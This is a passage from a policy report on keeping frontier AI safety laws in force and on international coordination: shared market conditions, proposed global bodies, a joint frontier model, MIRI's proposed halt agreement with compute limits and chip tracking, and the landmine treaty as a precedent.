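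These laws last partly because they demand little. CSIS cites SaferAI ratings in which the best company scored only 34% for risk management. A law that requires only what companies already do stops them from getting worse but gives them little reason to improve. A government could start with existing practice and let a regulator raise the requirements each year, though companies that accepted the first requirements may fight the later ones.

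Rules are more likely to stay in force when keeping them requires no new vote. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers automatically on 2 August 2026, and stopping that would have required the Commission, Parliament and most national governments to agree. In Britain, there will be no frontier AI law unless the government acts. A start date forces opponents of a rule to win a public vote, but it is not enough by itself, since it did not protect the high-risk duties.

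The same applies to keeping a law up to date. The AI Office can decide that a model below the usual computing threshold poses systemic risk and must follow the stricter duties. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general propose such a change, which would still have required a new law, but they dropped the provision.

### Early signs of weakening

A government rarely announces that it has stopped enforcing a safety law. The first signs usually have innocent explanations, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would rule them out.

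| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that the rule is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| A duty starts late | The technical standards are not ready | The government postpones it again after the standards are ready |
| The regulator has too few staff | Specialists are scarce and expensive | Its budget stays flat while the number of advanced models grows |
| The regulator keeps asking a company for information | The earlier answers were incomplete | Months pass without a test, an order or a decision to close the case |
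| A promise replaces a legal duty | The company can act before a law is ready | Nobody checks whether the company kept its promise |

By these measures, the EU's record is mixed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October critics were already complaining about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. The Commission has spent months putting questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which could be careful preparation for formal investigations or reluctance to confront American companies. If it has neither opened an investigation nor explained why not by the spring of 2027, reluctance will be the better explanation. The high-risk duties will offer a similar test in December 2027 if the standards are finished by then.

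A regulator can publish its own deadlines to make it harder for anyone to weaken safety rules quietly. It could, for instance, give itself 60 days after a company's final answer to test the model, issue an order or close the case. A minister who wanted the regulator to be lenient with a company would then have to change the deadline openly or explain why the regulator had missed it.

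## Acting jointly with other countries

A country that defends a safety rule alone faces a developer's threat to delay its models there, and perhaps American tariffs. If ten countries adopt the same rule, the developer loses sales in all ten by carrying out that threat. Countries that work together can also share testers, collect damages from a developer's assets in each other's territory, and control supplies that every frontier developer needs. But each of these gains can disappear if a country finds it profitable to break the agreement.

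### What a group can do that its members cannot

In the earlier example of market access, a developer leaves a country that accounts for 0.5% of its sales because it earns $75 million a year there and expects to lose $85 million to compliance and fines. In ten such countries, it earns $750 million. If they adopt one rule with one maximum fine, the expected cost is still $85 million, so the developer stays. If each country instead keeps its own fine of up to $1.5 billion, the expected fines alone total $750 million, and compliance costs make leaving all ten slightly better for the developer. The countries therefore need a single shared penalty as well as similar laws.

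Two of these countries with a common penalty would be enough to keep the developer selling, but a larger group could demand more. Two countries could impose up to $75 million a year in compliance costs before the developer left, while ten could impose up to $675 million.

| What members share | Agreement they need | Who might defect |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | The same duties, one maximum fine and one decision on whether to admit a model | A member that wants a new model early or fears tariffs more than the others do |
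| Evidence demands | One form for safety reports, and a promise to accept each other's reviews | A member that adds its own questions or leaks a company's secrets |
| Enforcement of judgments | A treaty that also covers financial loss and damage to data | The member where the developer keeps most of its assets |
| Testing staff | A joint budget, a secure site and rules on who sees the results | A member that uses the results without paying its share |
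| Chip-making supplies | Common export rules | The few members whose companies would lose the sales |

A developer could try to split the group by offering one member an early release. The other nine would still be a profitable market, so the rule could survive. But their ministers would have to explain why hospitals in a neighbouring country had a tool that their own lacked.

Mutual enforcement of judgments helps most when a developer's assets are spread across many countries. Suppose a developer keeps $200 million in each of the ten countries, and victims of a $10 billion harm have a 40% chance of collecting the rest of their damages elsewhere. If victims can count only on the assets in their own country, they collect $4.1 billion on average. The $100 million precaution from the liability examples then reduces the developer's expected damages by only $82 million, so the developer skips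 it. If courts in all ten countries enforce the judgment, victims collect $5.2 billion on average, and the precaution reduces expected damages by $104 million, slightly more than it costs.

Sharing testers is probably the easiest place to start. A country that can hire eight specialists might examine one model properly, while ten such countries could put 80 people in one institute, about twice the safety staff of the EU's AI Office. But developers might be less willing to show an unreleased model to ten governments than to one, because each additional government could leak secrets. The members would also have to agree on what to do when testers find a flaw in software that one country's intelligence service would like to exploit.

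Control over the supplies needed to make AI chips offers the most power, but only a few countries have it. As Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window*, a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and it relies on German optics. The Netherlands and Germany could in principle refuse to supply factories that make chips for developers of untested models. But the United States can also control exports of the machines because they contain American parts, and existing factories would keep producing chips for some time.

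The United States is already organising its partners around these supplies, but to guard against risks from China. In November 2026, it and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to those risks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). A government that relies on the United States for protection against China is unlikely to cut off American developers over a safety dispute.

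### The proposals on the table

By early December 2026, governments and the UN had put forward five main proposals for international action.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would do | Status | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Stability Board | Canada | Evaluate models before release | Under discussion with G7 and G20 governments | Canada has raised it in the G7, which includes the US, and with G20 countries; both belong to the G20 |
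| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway, with about 30 countries by November | Possibly create an institution for standards and verification | An invitation to UN members to explore the idea | Neither signed at the launch |
| Global AI pact | The EU | Not yet specified | Talks through the G7, G20 and UN | A global pact would need both |
| UN framework for managing AI risks | Secretary-General António Guterres | Set common baselines, with independent oversight | Guterres wants it by November 2027 | Both are UN members but could refuse to join |
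| Paris Call | France, five other countries and ten companies | Develop common tests and share results | Signed on 9 November; voluntary | Neither signed |

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in September that the world could use a body like the Financial Stability Board for technology. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that governments needed to set it up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). In the open letter that Uuk summarises, three European think tanks have asked the EU to back the plan.

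The comparison with finance shows the appeal of the idea and its limits. The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and its members include the United States and China. It has no legal power over banks. In June, for example, the Financial Stability Board (2026) asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for using AI, which it strongly encourages banks' directors to consult. Its standards matter because national regulators can write them into law and punish banks that break them.

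A technology board would have few regulators of that kind to support it. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models. If the board found a model dangerous, most of its members could only ask the developer to wait. They could change this by agreeing not to admit any model to their markets that the board had not examined, which would combine the board with the joint market condition described above. The board could then have an effect even if the United States stayed out, but only on models whose developers wanted to sell in the members' countries.

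On 21 September, Finland and Norway published their proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026, website of Finland's president), in which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The signers included Germany, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not Britain, France, Japan or India. By 2 November, about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

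Convening governments is much weaker than stopping a developer, but it could still be useful. No rule obliges the United States to convene other governments when an American laboratory builds a model that can attack power grids. A meeting before release would give them time to prepare, but it is difficult to learn that a foreign laboratory has crossed such a threshold. The United States was also rejecting any push to regulate AI that same week, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

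One advantage of the Paris Call, which President Macron promoted, is that some frontier developers have signed it. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), on the website of Canada's prime minister, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft alongside Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. They promise a common framework for testing frontier models and a public collection of test methods and non-sensitive results. This would help a country with few testers of its own.

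The French group CeSIA says the call is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The criticism is fair, because the signers set no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk, and Google and Meta did not sign. The signers do promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but in a country with no such standards for developers, a company can keep that promise without doing anything.

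At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He said they needed independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Near misses are among the gaps in the EU's and California's reporting rules. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. That could broaden support for a framework, since a country with no AI industry has little reason to pay to inspect other countries' laboratories unless it gets something in return.

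The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should build on two existing UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The panel can give all countries the same evidence. But the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution, and the General Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, so the UN cannot impose new rules on either country without its consent.

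The EU hopes that a global pact will be easier to reach now that the Democrats have won Congress. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its efforts after their win in November, having so far failed to persuade President Trump. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Congress can pass domestic safety laws, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but only the president can negotiate one. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump's approach in September was an agreement with AI executives that relied mainly on self-regulation.

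The EU could also build a smaller system with willing countries. CERRE recommends a "credible countermodel" in which the EU and middle powers agree on common priorities for AI, regulate moderately, and use competition law to spread private power among more companies. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind CERRE's paper, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. The plan could make its members less dependent on a few American companies. But if more companies built the most dangerous models, governments would have more laboratories to inspect, and CERRE acknowledges that a dispersed industry is harder for them to monitor.

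### Building a frontier model together

A group of countries could instead try to end its dependence by training its own frontier model. Anton Leicht told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that this might cost Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea about $500 billion in total over four years. Each year's spending would be roughly 0.4% of their combined economic output and about eight times what all AI firms in the EU raised in venture capital in 2025. Leicht expects every six months of delay to add around $100 billion to the cost.

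The project would need around 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips. If each used about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would need 4.5 gigawatts, more than twice the AI capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for Europe at the end of 2026. Nvidia might welcome another large customer, but it needs the American government's permission to export the chips. Leicht doubts that the government would grant it, since in June it would not even let foreigners use Anthropic's Fable 5.

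Engineers would also need AI agents to write much of the code, and the best agents are American. If the United States or its companies withheld them, the project would start slowly and fall further behind. Leicht suggests negotiating temporary access, then using the project's own first models to replace the American agents as soon as possible. The United States could also retaliate, for example by imposing tariffs or cutting the intelligence it shares with Europe.

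The main safety argument for the project is that its members would no longer need another government's permission to defend themselves. Their security agencies could search hospital software with a frontier model from the day it was ready. Their researchers could study the model from the inside, and their governments could decide to delay its release. In talks about a halt, they could offer to stop their own training of frontier models. Leicht argues that if access to the frontier matters as much as some people fear, every other strategy is a bet that the United States will stay reliable or that its lead will stop mattering.

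The main safety argument against a joint project is that it adds another competitor to the race, which usually raises the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A project close behind the leaders would also give the leaders less time for precautions. It would create another set of model parameters for spies to steal. Governments that had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars would be under pressure to sell the model quickly. A $500 billion project would also give its members a far stronger reason to weaken their own rules than Mistral gave France.

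The project is therefore more likely to bring independence than safety. A group could reduce the danger by promising to match only abilities that other companies had already released, to keep the model's weights secret, and to let outsiders check that it kept both promises. Such a model would put less pressure on the leading developers and could still replace an American model during a shutdown. But it would give defenders little or no head start over attackers, and that head start is one of the main reasons to want a frontier model.

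Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no clear customers. He would rather these countries supplied things that frontier AI companies need, such as data centres, manufacturing equipment and places to test new medicines, so that cutting the countries off would also hurt the United States.

### An agreement to halt

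Others want to stop the race instead of joining it. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American organisation, expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The plan would halt AI progress until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades, but would let people keep using existing AI.

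The draft regulates training by the amount of computation it uses:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb from the start of the report, Mistral could train a model like Large 4 on only about 3.4 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, far fewer than leading models use. The ban would therefore stop companies in non-frontier countries as well as frontier developers. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

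To enforce the limits, governments would first find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones, and track every new chip from the factory. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

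Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China essential to the agreement. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the others, the next closest developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose that the two governments lead a council to run the agreement, and bring in other countries through benefits, sanctions and, if necessary, direct disruption of forbidden projects.

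Epoch AI's figures support this view, since all countries other than the two leading ones together have at most 18% of the computing power installed since 2022. A halt without those two would leave most frontier development unaffected.

Other countries would still have some influence. Scher and colleagues would consider giving council seats to countries with special leverage over AI development, possibly including those that supply chip-making equipment. Smaller countries could also register their own chips and practise inspections before the leading countries were ready to negotiate. These steps would help answer the objection that nobody could verify a halt.

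The plan has serious drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose military or commercial secrets, and the new powers could help authoritarian governments. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could reasonably reject decades of delay. Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and that governments strictly limit other technologies that pose far lower risks. They admit that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

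### Whether the option is disappearing

Waiting for that political will could make a halt impossible. Barnett, who also works at MIRI and helped write the draft agreement, describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, entirely new approaches to AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of autonomous AI models.

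Better training methods weaken any fixed limit on computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take only 10²⁴ after about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into training methods that need less computation. Restrictions on human researchers will also achieve less as AI systems do more of the research.

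Stopping people from using a trained model is much harder than preventing its training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Its files may take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so no inspector could confirm that a laboratory had deleted every copy. If anyone could download a sufficiently dangerous model, governments would have to monitor small computer clusters as well as large data centres.

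Barnett doesn't know when it will be too late, and his figures range so widely that any date is a guess. His argument still gives governments a reason to take inexpensive steps early. Keeping records of who owns AI chips costs little, even if nobody ever needs them, but reconstructing them after years of resale and smuggling could be impossible. A country can start by recording the chips in data centres on its own territory. A joint frontier project would make chips harder to track by putting millions more of them in new places, unless its members opened the sites to inspection from the start.

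### A treaty that began without the great powers

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines is a good test of sceptics' claim that international rules cannot bind a leading country that doesn't want them. Smaller countries wrote the treaty over American objections, and its results are well documented.

Governments first tried to restrict mines through a UN weapons convention that worked by consensus, so any large military power could block a ban. When those talks produced only limited rules in 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing countries to return to Ottawa the next year to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote a draft, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and campaigners pressured governments. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other countries refused, and 122 of them signed in December 1997 without the United States, China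 or Russia.

The treaty could take effect once any 40 countries had ratified it, and it entered into force in March 1999. By contrast, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so it is still not in force.

More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by groups that campaigned for the treaty banning them, now lists about a dozen producers. Countries that joined the treaty have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 9 in 2013, but wars pushed them back up to about 17 a day in 2024.

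The United States changed its conduct too. It has hardly used these mines since 1991, and Presidents Obama and Biden both promised to follow most of the treaty's rules outside Korea. Only part of this change can be credited to the treaty, since Congress had already banned exports in 1992. The promises also did not last. President Trump cancelled Obama's policy in 2020, and Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. The sceptics are right that the treaty never bound the United States, but it still achieved something without American membership.

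AI is a harder case for two reasons. Most armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, but governments expect frontier AI to bring large economic and military gains. And many of the countries that signed in Ottawa made, stored or used mines themselves, so the ban reduced the danger as soon as they obeyed it. If the 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call banned frontier training on their own territory, they would stop almost no training, because none of them hosts a frontier developer. The mine ban is a better precedent for joint conditions of sale, since these countries buy frontier models and can refuse untested ones. It also suggests that willing countries should bring their agreement into force without waiting for the United States or China.

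The mine treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Less than a year later, Estonia, Finland and Latvia signed the call for control of frontier AI. Members can leave the mine treaty six months after giving notice. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need about that long to catch up with American developers that had stopped, so an AI agreement with the same exit rule would give the remaining members little time to respond.
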